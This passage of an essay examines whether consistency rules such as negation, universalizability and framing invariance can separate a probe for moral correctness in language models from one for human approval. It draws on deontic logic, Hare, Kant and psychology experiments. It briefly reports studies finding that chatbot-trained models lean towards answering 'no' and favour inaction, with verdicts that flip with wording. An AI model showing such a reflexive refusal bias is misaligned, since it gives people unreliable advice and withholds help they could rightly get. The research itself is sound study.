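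The mistake is easy to make in English because "should not" looks like the denial of "should" but normally means that the act is wrong. The same ambiguity affects how researchers score models' answers. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit of models' ethical decisions, counts disagreement with "They should NOT rob the store" as endorsing robbery. Strictly, disagreeing with that sentence only commits someone to the view that the robbery is permissible.

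By this scoring, open-source models endorsed the proposed acts 29 percent of the time when the statement used "should" and 80 percent of the time when it used "should not". A consistent model would produce the same figures if it treated 29 percent of the acts as obligatory, 51 percent as merely permissible and 20 percent as forbidden. Those would be strange judgments about acts such as robbery, and commercial models endorsed the acts much less often under "should not". The audit's explanation, that the open-source models overlook the "not", is therefore probably right for much of the gap, but the scoring cannot show how much.

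### Which side means "wrong"

CCS does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". On moral questions, a researcher who read the scale backwards would take the probe to be marking cruelty as acceptable and kept promises as wrong. Checking the negation rule would not reveal the error, because the reversed outputs for a claim and its denial still add up to 1.

Rules for "and" can reveal it, such as the rule that anyone obliged to do both A and B is obliged to do A. Suppose Ana is obliged to help her brother move but is not obliged to do both that and buy him a sofa.

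| Claim | Correct verdict | Reversed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is obliged to help her brother and buy him a sofa | 0 | 1 |
| Ana is obliged to help her brother | 1 | 0 |

The correct verdicts obey the rule, which applies only where there is an obligation to do both. The reversed verdicts break it because they include an obligation to do both but no obligation to help. A researcher could choose the reading with fewer violations without knowing any of the correct answers.

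Philosophers dispute this rule, however. It follows from a more general principle, inheritance, which holds that if something is obligatory then so is everything that logically follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two well-known objections:

- **Ross's paradox.** If you are obliged to mail a letter, inheritance implies that you are obliged to mail it or burn it. You could then apparently fulfil an obligation by burning the letter.
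- **The Good Samaritan.** Jones is obliged to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. "Jones helps Smith and someone has robbed Smith" entails that someone has robbed Smith, so inheritance appears to make the robbery obligatory.

Defenders of inheritance reply that "mail it or burn it" sounds odd only because nobody who knew the letter had to be mailed would say it. They treat the Good Samaritan as a puzzle about conditional obligations, in this case what Jones must do given that the robbery has happened. Other philosophers reject inheritance and work with weaker logics.

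If inheritance is false, correct judgments sometimes violate it, and a probe trained to obey it strictly could miss correctness. Using the rule only to choose a direction is safer, because the rule then only has to hold more often under the right reading than under the reversed one. Burns and colleagues' method avoids the dispute because it joins whole claims, as in "Ana is obliged to help her brother, and Ana is obliged to buy him a sofa". This requires only the ordinary logic of "and", with no assumption about obligations to do two things together.

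Either method would also find the right direction for a probe that tracks approval, if approval mostly obeys the rule. People who think Ana must do both things normally agree that she must do each, although majority verdicts can break rules that connect several claims.

### Approval as a fact and as an attitude

"Most people would call it wrong for Ana to break her promise" is a factual claim about people, so either it or its denial is true, however confused those people may be. A feature that represents whether the claim is true therefore automatically satisfies the negation rule.

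Attitudes don't follow negation as neatly, because failing to disapprove of something differs from approving of it. Suppose 45 of 100 people say that Ana's act is wrong, 40 say that it is not wrong, and 15 have no view, so neither verdict has a majority. A probe that detects whether most people accept a statement would output 0 for both "It is wrong" and "It is not wrong", and its loss would be 1. But the model might instead represent which verdict has more support, or what people would say if they had to choose. Either feature would have opposite values on the two statements, except in an exact tie.

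### The negation problem for expressivism

The gap between not disapproving and approving causes trouble for expressivists, who hold that "Stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval instead of reporting a fact. They have to explain what "Stealing is not wrong" expresses and why it contradicts the original sentence. Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, argued that even such simple negations pose a fundamental difficulty. A report of what someone thinks has more places for "not" than a report of what someone disapproves of:

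| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon does not think that wearing red is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of wearing red |
| Jon thinks that not wearing red is wrong | Jon disapproves of not wearing red |
| Jon thinks that wearing red is not wrong | ? |

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, shows that "Wearing red is not wrong" cannot express a kind of disapproval. He assumes that two states of disapproval conflict when their objects exclude each other, just as two beliefs conflict when they cannot both be true. Suppose the sentence expresses disapproval of some X. To conflict with disapproval of wearing red, X must exclude wearing red. Likewise, "Not wearing red is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some Y that excludes not wearing red. Nobody can both wear red and not wear it, so X and Y exclude each other, and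 the two sentences should conflict. But both sentences are true if wearing red is permissible but not required.

Like a researcher who has only the badly built contrast pair, an expressivist who has only disapproval to work with can capture "wrong to do" and "wrong not to do", but not "not wrong". Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, observe that the problem disappears for a strict utilitarian who considers every act either required, because it maximises welfare, or forbidden, because it does not. Nothing is then merely permissible, so the bad contrast pair would be harmless too. Schwartz and Hom think this solution requires giving up a great deal.

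A natural reply is that "not wrong" expresses a separate attitude, tolerance. Schroeder objects that this assumes disapproval and tolerance conflict without explaining why. Two conflicting beliefs are the same attitude towards incompatible contents, whereas disapproval and tolerance of stealing are different attitudes towards the same act. More complex sentences would require further attitudes, with further unexplained conflicts between them. Schroeder raises another objection to Allan Gibbard's theory, which explains moral views by comparing them with those of imaginary planners who have decided for or against every act. These planners are never indifferent, so the theory cannot account for merely permissible acts.

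Schroeder's own solution divides disapproval into a general attitude, which he calls being for, and an object, such as blaming. To think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people for stealing, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. This supplies the missing place for "not". It also lets the conflict between the two thoughts be explained in the same way as a conflict between beliefs, provided that being for two incompatible things is inconsistent.

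In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder reply that every theory must take some conflict as basic. They choose the conflict between assenting to a claim and dissenting from it, as when someone answers both "yes" and "no" to one question. They explain "wrong" by a rule of inference on which assenting to "Stealing is wrong" commits a person to disapproving of stealing, and disapproving of stealing commits them to assenting to the claim. "Stealing is not wrong" is then another claim people can assent to, so "not" does not need an attitude of its own.

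Schwartz and Hom instead trace the problem to words such as "required", "permissible" and "forbidden", which they believe contain a hidden "all" or "some". They compare this to loving tennis, understood as liking everything about it. Someone may like tennis, but not in all ways, which leaves a place for "not" between loving tennis and disliking it.

If one of these solutions works, an expressivist can use the negation rule for moral claims as freely as a realist can. The rule would still not favour correctness over approval, because a language model can represent people's disapproval as a fact about them, and the rule holds for facts about people on any of these theories.

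### What logic alone rules out

The negation rule excludes features that take the same value on a claim and its denial, and the rules for "and" exclude features that reverse every verdict. Neither excludes a bad moral code, because having bad values is different from reversing every verdict. A code that makes cruelty obligatory and kindness forbidden can fully follow the logic of "not", "and" and "obligatory".

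The rules of standard deontic logic are weak. The logic treats some possible worlds as acceptable and counts something as obligatory if it holds in all the acceptable ones. Its only condition is that at least one world must be acceptable. If Ana can either perform or not perform each of three acts, there are eight possible worlds and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways to choose which are acceptable. Each choice gives a different code, and all 255 codes satisfy the logic. At most one is correct, and another may be the code that people approve of once their verdicts are made consistent.

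### An experiment with safe and harmful statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran CCS on 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using pairs that each contain a harmful statement and a safe one. Some pairs differ by a negation. Others express opposing views without strictly contradicting each other, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". One dataset has 622 pairs of both types, and another has 625 pairs that should differ only by negation. A control dataset contains the same 625 pairs with "not" replaced by the meaningless string "ttt".

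Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so every pair yields four texts. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ its outputs for the harmful statement. Sadiekh and colleagues use three measures:

- **Separation accuracy** is the share of statements that the probe sorts correctly into safe and harmful.
- **Polar consistency** is ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻), where the sign of a number is 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The measure is near 0 when saying "Yes" to one statement gets the same score as saying "No" to the other. The two signs make it negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other.
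- **The contradiction index** is s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻. It is high when the probe scores both statements as true or both as false.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, separation accuracy was above 62.5 percent in 52.4 percent of layers and at least 75 percent in 28 percent of layers. In smaller models, the figures were 19 and 1.6 percent. Models with further training, for example to follow instructions, did better on all three measures.

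In the larger models, replacing "not" with "ttt" shifted polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The two main datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. This suggests that the probes respond to negation, although "ttt" also turns a sentence into nonsense, which could account for part of the shift.

Even in layers with at least 75 percent accuracy, the probes were not strongly consistent, with a median contradiction index of 0.410. A probe that gave 0.5 to every text would score 0.5, and a fully consistent probe would score about 0.41 if it gave only 0.71 to one side and 0.29 to the other.

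Some of the pairs are also poorly constructed. In an extended version of the paper, Sadiekh and colleagues list "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles" as a pair from the negation dataset. Both would be false if women were competent but unexceptional leaders, and a probe that correctly marked both as false would have a contradiction index of 1. "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected" come closer to a proper moral pair, since one forbids what the other permits. Most listed examples are stereotypes about groups, and few are moral verdicts.

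The sign problem affects these measures too. In a worked example, a probe that favours the safe statements has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17, while one that favours the harmful statements scores 0.003 and 0.20. Replacing every output p with 1 − p never changes polar consistency, and it does not change the contradiction index if the outputs for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. Separation accuracy does not identify the direction either, since Sadiekh and colleagues list both probes at 75 percent or higher. Even if the direction were known, a feature for what people today consider acceptable to say would separate the pairs as well as a feature for truth, because the labels "safe" and "harmful" record human judgments.

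## Universalizability

The logic of "not", "and" and "obligatory" allows a code to excuse Ana for breaking her promise while condemning everyone else who does the same thing in the same circumstances. Universalizability rules this out by requiring that a verdict on one case hold for every case alike in the relevant respects. But philosophers use the word for at least three requirements:

- **The name swap:** the verdict must stay the same when different individuals fill the same positions.
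- **The role swap:** whoever gives the verdict must be able to accept it from every position in the case.
- **The everyone test:** the policy behind the act must survive everyone's adopting it.

Research on language models often blurs different senses of universalizability. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) judges models' proposals with a checklist, and its universalizability item covers both whether a proposal makes an exception only for oneself and whether its standard would be acceptable from a disadvantaged position. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) measures universalizability as the consistent use of principles across contexts, a standard that a consistent defender of caste could meet.

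### Swapping the names

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare explained universalizability to mean that people contradict themselves if they give different verdicts on two situations while admitting that the situations have the same universal properties. A universal property is one that a speaker can describe without referring to any particular individual. For example, having promised to help one's brother is a universal property, but being Ana is not.

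In the swapped case, Ana's brother, Ben, has promised to help her move house but would rather go to the concert. All their other circumstances are swapped too, including how much each of them needs the help. *Richard M Hare*, an introduction to Hare's work, uses a similar example, in which a person reasons badly if they condemn my breaking a promise to you but excuse your breaking the same promise to me.

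To check a probe, a researcher can write the claim x, "It is wrong for Ana to break her promise to Ben", and a version x′ with the names exchanged throughout, and add a penalty:

name penalty = [p(x) − p(x′)]²

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 give a name penalty of 0.04. The penalty has to accompany the negation rule, because a probe that gives every text the same score has a penalty of 0.

Swapping the names "Ana" and "Ben" turns a sister's promise into a brother's, so a moral code that treats men and women differently could fail the check without breaking Hare's rule. Swapping two women's names avoids this problem. Experiments that compare rights across identity groups also test whether a model treats properties such as sex as irrelevant.

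Replacing Ana's name with someone else's does not settle whether her act is wrong, because a person can pass this test by judging the act wrong for both people or permissible for both. Hare accepted in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that no substantive moral judgment follows from universalizability alone.

### Swapping the roles

Hare drew further conclusions from universalizability by combining it with the idea that anyone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example from *Freedom and Reason*. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if B says "I ought to imprison A", he commits himself to a principle under which C should imprison him, and he is unlikely to accept that. The argument applies even if B has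 no debts, because the principle also covers the imagined case in which B is in A's situation.

In *Moral Thinking*, the person judging imagines being in each person's position, with that person's preferences, and gives all those preferences equal weight. Hare concluded that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall. Suppose the concert is worth 3 to Ana and her help is worth 6 to Ben. Breaking the promise then scores 3 − 6 = −3 and is wrong. If five friends have also offered to carry boxes, so that Ben loses only 1, it scores 3 − 1 = 2 and is permissible. Hare recommended that people follow firm everyday principles and use such sums only to choose between principles, because people who feel like breaking a promise lack the time and information to do the sums and favour themselves.

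J. L. Mackie objected in Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984) that taking up every person's position does not settle how to combine them. Suppose a plan makes one person worse off by 10 units and twelve others better off by 1 each. The net gain is 2, but someone who expected to live all thirteen lives separately might still refuse to let one of them go so badly. Mackie would protect each life with basic rights. Hare replied in the same volume that giving everyone a fair go just means giving equal weight to equal interests.

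A researcher could turn the role swap into a weak or a strong check. In the weak check, the researcher rewrites the case from each position ("You promised your brother ...", "Your sister promised you ...") and requires the same verdict each time. This would catch a feature such as "this benefits the person addressed", but a code that always favors creditors would pass, since its verdict is the same whichever party is addressed.

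The strong check is closer to Hare's idea. A probe cannot sincerely accept anything, so the researcher would have to estimate how much each person wants each outcome, choose a way to combine the estimates, and compare the result with the probe's verdict. It could eliminate many rivals, but it is no longer a consistency constraint, because it specifies the right verdict in each case. Anyone who rejects Hare's way of combining preferences will reject some of those verdicts.

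### Supposing that everyone does it

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that one should act only on a maxim that one can also will to be a universal law. A maxim is the policy on which a person acts, including its purpose. Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, although he knows that he cannot. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get money by making one. Kant objects to the maxim because it contradicts itself as a universal law, not because the false promises would do harm.

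Ana's case fits less neatly, because she meant her promise when she made it. Suppose her maxim is "I will break a promise whenever I would rather do something else". If everyone acted on it, promises would give no assurance and Ben would never have counted on her, but Ana could still go to the concert. A Kantian can answer that promising would then die out, leaving her no promise to break, or that she will sometimes need to rely on others and so cannot will a world in which nobody trusts promises. Both answers imply that her act is wrong, but they are more disputable than the argument against the man who borrows money.

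The everyday question "What if everybody did that?" is about consequences. Taken literally, it implies that becoming a dentist is wrong, since a society of only dentists would collapse. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) therefore ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. This version doesn't rule out becoming a dentist, because most people already feel free to become dentists and don't want to.

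A researcher could pair "It is permissible for Ana to break this promise" with "Things would go badly if everyone felt free to break such promises", and penalise a probe for scoring both highly. The second sentence is a prediction, so a probe trained on factual labels might be able to judge it. But when the prediction is true, this check also determines the moral verdict. The researcher must also decide which promises count as "such promises".

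### Three conventional codes

The tests come apart when applied to whole codes. The tribes in the table are invented.

| Code | Name swap | Role swap | Everyone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who enters a place of worship must cover their head | Passes | Passes if visitors don't much mind | Passes |
| Anyone whose parents did "unclean" work must stay away from the village well | Passes | Fails for most people | Unclear |
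| Members of the Arda tribe may take other people's cattle, and nobody else may | Fails | Fails for most people | Depends on the maxim |

A dress rule can be universalized, and so can its opposite. Synagogues traditionally expect men to cover their heads and churches expect men to uncover them, and either custom works when everyone follows it. A feature that represents "breaks the local dress rule" would therefore pass the name-swap test just as well as a feature for moral wrongness would.

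The caste code passes the name swap because it mentions no individuals. If two villagers exchanged parents, the ban would move from one to the other. Nobody chooses their parents, but the name swap does not test whether a property is a fair basis for treating people differently. In his reply to Mackie, Hare admitted that a principle permitting anyone to commit rape would pass the purely formal test, just as one forbidding it would. The role swap is more demanding, since few people could accept the ban if they imagined being thirsty and subject to it. The result of Kant's test is less clear. A village could enforce the code for centuries without defeating the code's purpose, so the objection would have to be that nobody can will such a law. The code more directly violates Kant's separate requirement to treat people as ends in themselves.

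The tribal code fails the name swap. If the Arda and their neighbours, the Belu, exchanged all their universal properties, the code would still favour the Arda. Its defenders could save it by replacing "the Arda" with "the tribe that descends from the first settlers of the valley". The same people would benefit, but the code would now pass, because after a swap the privilege would go to whichever tribe had that ancestry. The name swap therefore detects favouritism only when the code names the group it favours.

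### The fanatic

The role swap relies on people's unwillingness to suffer what they prescribe for others. Hare recognised in *Freedom and Reason* that some people might be willing. His fanatic is so devoted to an ideal that he would accept its consequences for himself. The chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) sets out a liberal's case against a fascist of this kind. In the village with the well, the fanatic might be a man from a high-caste family who says, "If my parents had done unclean work, you should keep me away too." If he means it, he is consistent. He resembles the ideally coherent eccentric, an imaginary person whose values are bizarre but don't contradict each other.

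According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences whose weight depends on how strong and how common they are. Suppose the man's ideal has a strength of 50, and each of the 40 people excluded by the ban has a preference against it with a strength of 5. The total is 50 − 200 = −150, so he cannot endorse the ban if he gives every position equal weight. In Hare's view, insisting on it anyway would be a kind of egoism.

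This is a good answer to one fanatic, but it fails if there are enough of them. If 300 villagers each hold the ideal with a strength of 1, the total becomes 300 − 200 = 100, and the same reasoning supports the ban. Hare could refuse to count preferences about how other people live, which would give the right result at the well, and in places he asks only for a narrower impartiality between people's interests. But excluding those preferences is a substantive moral choice, and Hare had hoped to derive his theory from the logic of moral words.

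In his earlier book *Ethics* (1977), Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization. In the first, a person ignores which individuals are involved. In the second, the person imagines being in another's place but keeps their own tastes and values, and in the third, they take on the other's tastes and values too. Hare's method needs all three stages, but Mackie thought ordinary moral concepts may contain only the first one or two. If so, a fanatic who imagines being thirsty but keeps his belief in caste might be using "ought" correctly.

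The fanatic makes it harder to use the role swap to rule out approval. If people of every caste in a village sincerely endorsed the ban, a feature that represents what the villagers approve of would pass the test from every position.

### Choosing the description

Ana could try to escape by narrowing her maxim: "Anyone may break a promise to help a brother move house if a band she has loved since she was fifteen is playing its last concert that day, forty minutes away." The maxim names nobody, but perhaps only Ana will ever meet its conditions. If so, universalising it adds only one broken promise, and promising survives. Levine and colleagues raise the same problem with the example of John, who uses a new fishing hook on July 17. The rule to universalise might be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on July 17.

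One Kantian reply is that a maxim must state the policy the person really acts on. If Ana would also have gone to hear another band, or travelled an hour, then the particular band and travel time do not belong in her maxim. This handles excuses invented afterwards, but not the case of someone who really acts on a very narrow policy. It is also hard to apply to a probe, because the description of an act that a probe receives may not include any motives.

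Hare has a different reply. He distinguished universal rules, which mention no individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide range of cases. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always tell the truth", but it is just as universal. A narrow rule is therefore legitimate, but however detailed Ana's rule is, she must still accept it in the imagined case where the roles are swapped, so that she is surrounded by boxes and Ben has the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about lying. A liar can always find some general feature that separates his lies from other people's, but he will probably be unable to prescribe the distinction sincerely when he imagines himself as the victim. Hare's reply is the better one, but it still fails against a fanatic.

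A researcher who wants to avoid the role swap has to list the relevant properties. Suppose the list contains k yes-or-no properties, and the probe must give the same verdict on any two cases that agree on all of them. There are then 2ᵏ kinds of case, and 2 to the power 2ᵏ codes that meet the requirement. If the three properties are whether the person made a promise, whether breaking it would cause harm, and whether the other person belongs to a low caste, there are 8 kinds of case and 256 codes, including some on which promises to low-caste people do not count. Removing caste from the list leaves 4 kinds of case and 16 codes, none of which discriminates by caste.

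A shorter list of morally relevant properties rules out caste codes, but the demand for consistency does not help to choose that list. A list that includes every detail makes each case unique, so any set of verdicts passes, while an empty list requires the same verdict on every act. A researcher could choose the list by finding which properties change people's verdicts, but that would build approval into the constraint.

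### What people do with "What if everyone did that?"

Levine and colleagues tested whether ordinary people's judgments follow the everyone test. They used threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. Their model compares how well things go if nobody acts, U(0), with how well they go if all n people who would like to act do so, U(n):

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

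Here τ sets how strongly the difference affects the verdict, and β sets how strict people are when there is no difference. With τ = 2 and β = 0, the model gives the act a 12 percent chance of being judged acceptable if everyone's acting would lower the total from 0 to −1, and a 60 percent chance if it would raise the total from 0 to 0.2.

In the main experiment, about 600 participants read a story in which 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. Up to two people can use it without harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will certainly die out. John wants to use it. In one version, nobody else is interested. In the other, all 19 others would like to use it but have decided not to, because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John will be the only user and knows it, so his using the hook does no harm. Yet 76 percent called his using it acceptable when nobody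 else was interested, and only 44 percent did when everyone was.

Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm. To test this, Levine and colleagues gave 250 people stories in which everyone else was interested in the hook but stuck to traditional methods out of personal commitment. The stories differed only in whether the fish would die out if too many people used the hook. When there was no such danger, 93 percent found John's act acceptable, compared with 51 percent when there was. A norm against the hook cannot easily explain that gap, since the others behaved identically in both stories.

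Another experiment separated Kant's idea of a self-defeating policy from concern for everyone's welfare. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil, the fishermen would lose their fish, but John's business would still profit. Acceptance of his using it fell from 71 percent when the fishermen had no interest in the oil to 42 percent when they all wanted it. Participants seem to have cared about what would happen to everybody, whether or not John's own plan would fail.

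Many people, however, did not universalise. Levine and colleagues asked 350 participants to judge John's act six times, with between 0 and 19 other people interested. Fifty-five percent always called it acceptable, 18 percent never did, and only 27 percent changed their verdicts. In that last group, acceptance fell mainly where the number of interested people crossed the danger threshold. The model fits this group well, but Levine and colleagues fitted it only to this group. They had also excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing control questions, so the share of people who change their verdicts could be different in the wider public.

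The evidence from children is weaker. Levine and colleagues asked children aged 4 to 11 whether a boy may take a stone from a path for his collection. In response to the first story they heard, more children said yes when no one else wanted a stone. But of the 180 who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

Later work in psychology treats universalization as a way of finding rules that everyone could agree to. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review, groups it with imagined bargaining and with reasoning about what "we" should do. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) argues that universalization is probably slow and deliberate, because imagining a world in which everyone is free to act takes a lot of information. If so, crowdworkers' quick clicks may reflect universalization less than considered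 judgments do.

### Language models and shared resources

Experiments with language models have mostly tested whether the everyone test changes behaviour. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), models played agents who drew on a shared resource each month, such as a stock of fish. The experimenters added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The resource then survived four months longer on average, and efficiency rose by 24 percent, excluding two combinations in which the resource had already lasted as long as possible. But the sentence also told the agents the largest sustainable catch, so they may have benefited from the number without any concern for fairness.

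The advice also became less necessary as models improved. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fish stock going for the full twelve months with or without the advice. Weaker models typically took more than 70 percent of the fish in the first month and had none left within a month or two. An agent can fish sustainably out of self-interest, so this behavior does not show whether a model contains a feature for wrongness that passes the everyone test.

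### How much of this approval inherits

A model that accurately predicts human moral verdicts has to predict the drop from 76 to 44 percent in the fishing experiment. Its representation of approval must therefore depend on how many others would like to use the hook, even though John's act has the same effects in both versions. Human verdicts will usually pass the name swap even more easily, because most people have no reason to judge Ana differently from a stranger called Carla in the same position. The exceptions are perhaps verdicts on celebrities, politicians and members of their own group. An accurate model of approval would thus satisfy part of universalizability because human verdicts do, even if it had no feature for correctness.

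A feature that tracks the share of people who approve would respond to the danger threshold in all three experiments, but one that tracks the majority verdict would respond in only the first. In that experiment, the main one on fishing, the majority verdict changed from acceptable to unacceptable, as the everyone test requires. In the experiment about norms, the danger of collapse cut acceptance to 51 percent, still a majority. In the experiment where participants judged the act six times, the 55 percent who always accepted it kept the majority verdict the same throughout.

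Those failures could help a researcher rule out majority approval, but only if correctness passes the everyone test, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. John gains from using the hook, and no one else loses any fish. A utilitarian who judges each act by its actual consequences would call his use of it permissible. It would also be permissible under Hare's sum of preferences, unless the other holidaymakers strongly resented John's catch. If that verdict is correct, a probe that had found correctness would fail the everyone test at the lake.

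## Giving the same verdict under different wordings

Framing invariance requires the same verdict on a single case however it is described, whereas universalizability compares different cases. It rules out approval that changes with the wording. But before applying it, a researcher has to decide which descriptions differ only in wording, and that decision can prejudge an ethical question. This makes the constraint less safe than it may look, even though few people think that rewording a description of an act can make the act wrong.

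### A penalty for changing the verdict

Let D be a set of descriptions that a researcher has declared equivalent. A feature is framing-invariant over D if it gives the same verdict on every description in D. For a probe, the researcher can add a penalty for each pair of descriptions d and d′:

framing penalty = [p(d) − p(d′)]²

Here p(d) is the probe's output when the claim "the act is wrong" follows description d. If D has more than two members, the researcher averages the penalty over all pairs.

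Suppose a lifeboat captain is on her way to one drowning swimmer when she learns that five others are drowning in the opposite direction. She has time to reach either the one or the five. The researcher writes out these facts and ends the text in two ways:

- "By turning round, she will save five people. It is wrong for her to turn round."
- "By turning round, she will leave one person to drown. It is wrong for her to turn round."

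If the probe gives 0.2 to the first text and 0.7 to the second, the framing penalty is 0.5² = 0.25. Suppose it also gives 0.8 and 0.3 to the matching texts that end in "It is not wrong". Each wording then has a consistency penalty of 0, so the negation rule alone does not detect that the probe's verdict changes from "not wrong" to "wrong" between the two wordings.

The framing penalty depends only on how spread out the outputs are. If a third wording scores 0.3, the three pairs contribute 0.25, 0.01 and 0.16, for an average of 0.14. The average is always twice the sample variance of the outputs, so adding the same amount to every output leaves it unchanged. A probe would have a penalty of 0 whether it gave all three texts 0.2 or gave them all 0.7.

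### How much wording affects people

The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

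Trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another, show similar effects. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) worded dilemmas in terms of killing for half their participants and in terms of saving for the other half. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced the answers. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas affected answers in one series but had no major effect in two others.

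Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, left both studies out of her survey of framing experiments because choosing a programme is not the same as judging it morally right. In one experiment she included, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the participants who first read a version in which the buyer is a stranger, 88 percent rated the lie as worse when the buyer is a friend. Of those who read the friend version first, 66 percent did. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined 22 percent of the judgments and that the other 78 percent would have been the same in either order. Across the experiments with a statistically significant effect, the share of judgments unaffected by framing averaged about 80 percent.

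She uses this figure against the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. She thinks 80 percent may well be reliable enough for provisional trust at first, and that verdicts on clear everyday cases are probably steadier than verdicts on dilemmas. That seems reasonable, but her subtraction measures only the net change. If 30 people in 100 would switch from "wrong" to "not wrong" and 10 would switch the other way, the percentages would differ by 20 points although 40 people would change their verdicts. The share of verdicts that survived rewording in those experiments could therefore be lower than 80 percent.

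A shift of this size can also reverse a majority. In another experiment from the survey, 66 percent of participants judged an act worse than an omission when they read about the omission first, compared with 39 percent when they read about the act first.

Expertise doesn't seem to make moral verdicts much more consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested professional philosophers on a trolley case and a version of the disease problem. Wording and order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as those of other academics. The effects were no smaller when the philosophers had to pause and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case. Later studies have confirmed the findings about order, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

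### How much wording affects language models

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with people. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was worded the opposite way. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" versions of a question averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without chatbot training showed neither. Chatbot training may therefore make a model's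 answers more sensitive to wording.

The gap between "should" and "should not" described earlier could in principle arise because models consider many acts merely permissible. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), an audit of 16 models, found little sign of this. Using the same scoring, it found that small open models endorsed proposed acts 24 percent of the time under "should" and 77 percent under "should not", but human coders found a judgment of mere permissibility in only 1 of 198 labelled responses. The coders also found that scoring answers only as "agree" or "disagree" overstated genuine endorsement by 38 percent.

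Not every change of wording has a large effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and asked four models who was at fault.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the model judges the same text again) | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
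| Adding a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |

Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than rerunning the model did. The effect of the added remarks is harder to interpret, because other people's opinions may be evidence about what happened. Retelling the story is closer to a pure change of wording, and it changed about a quarter of the verdicts.

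Newer models still have this problem, but behind their unstable answers there is often a fairly stable verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, asking about each act both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" means endorsement, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" means endorsement. Then

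stance z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias b = p₊ − p₋

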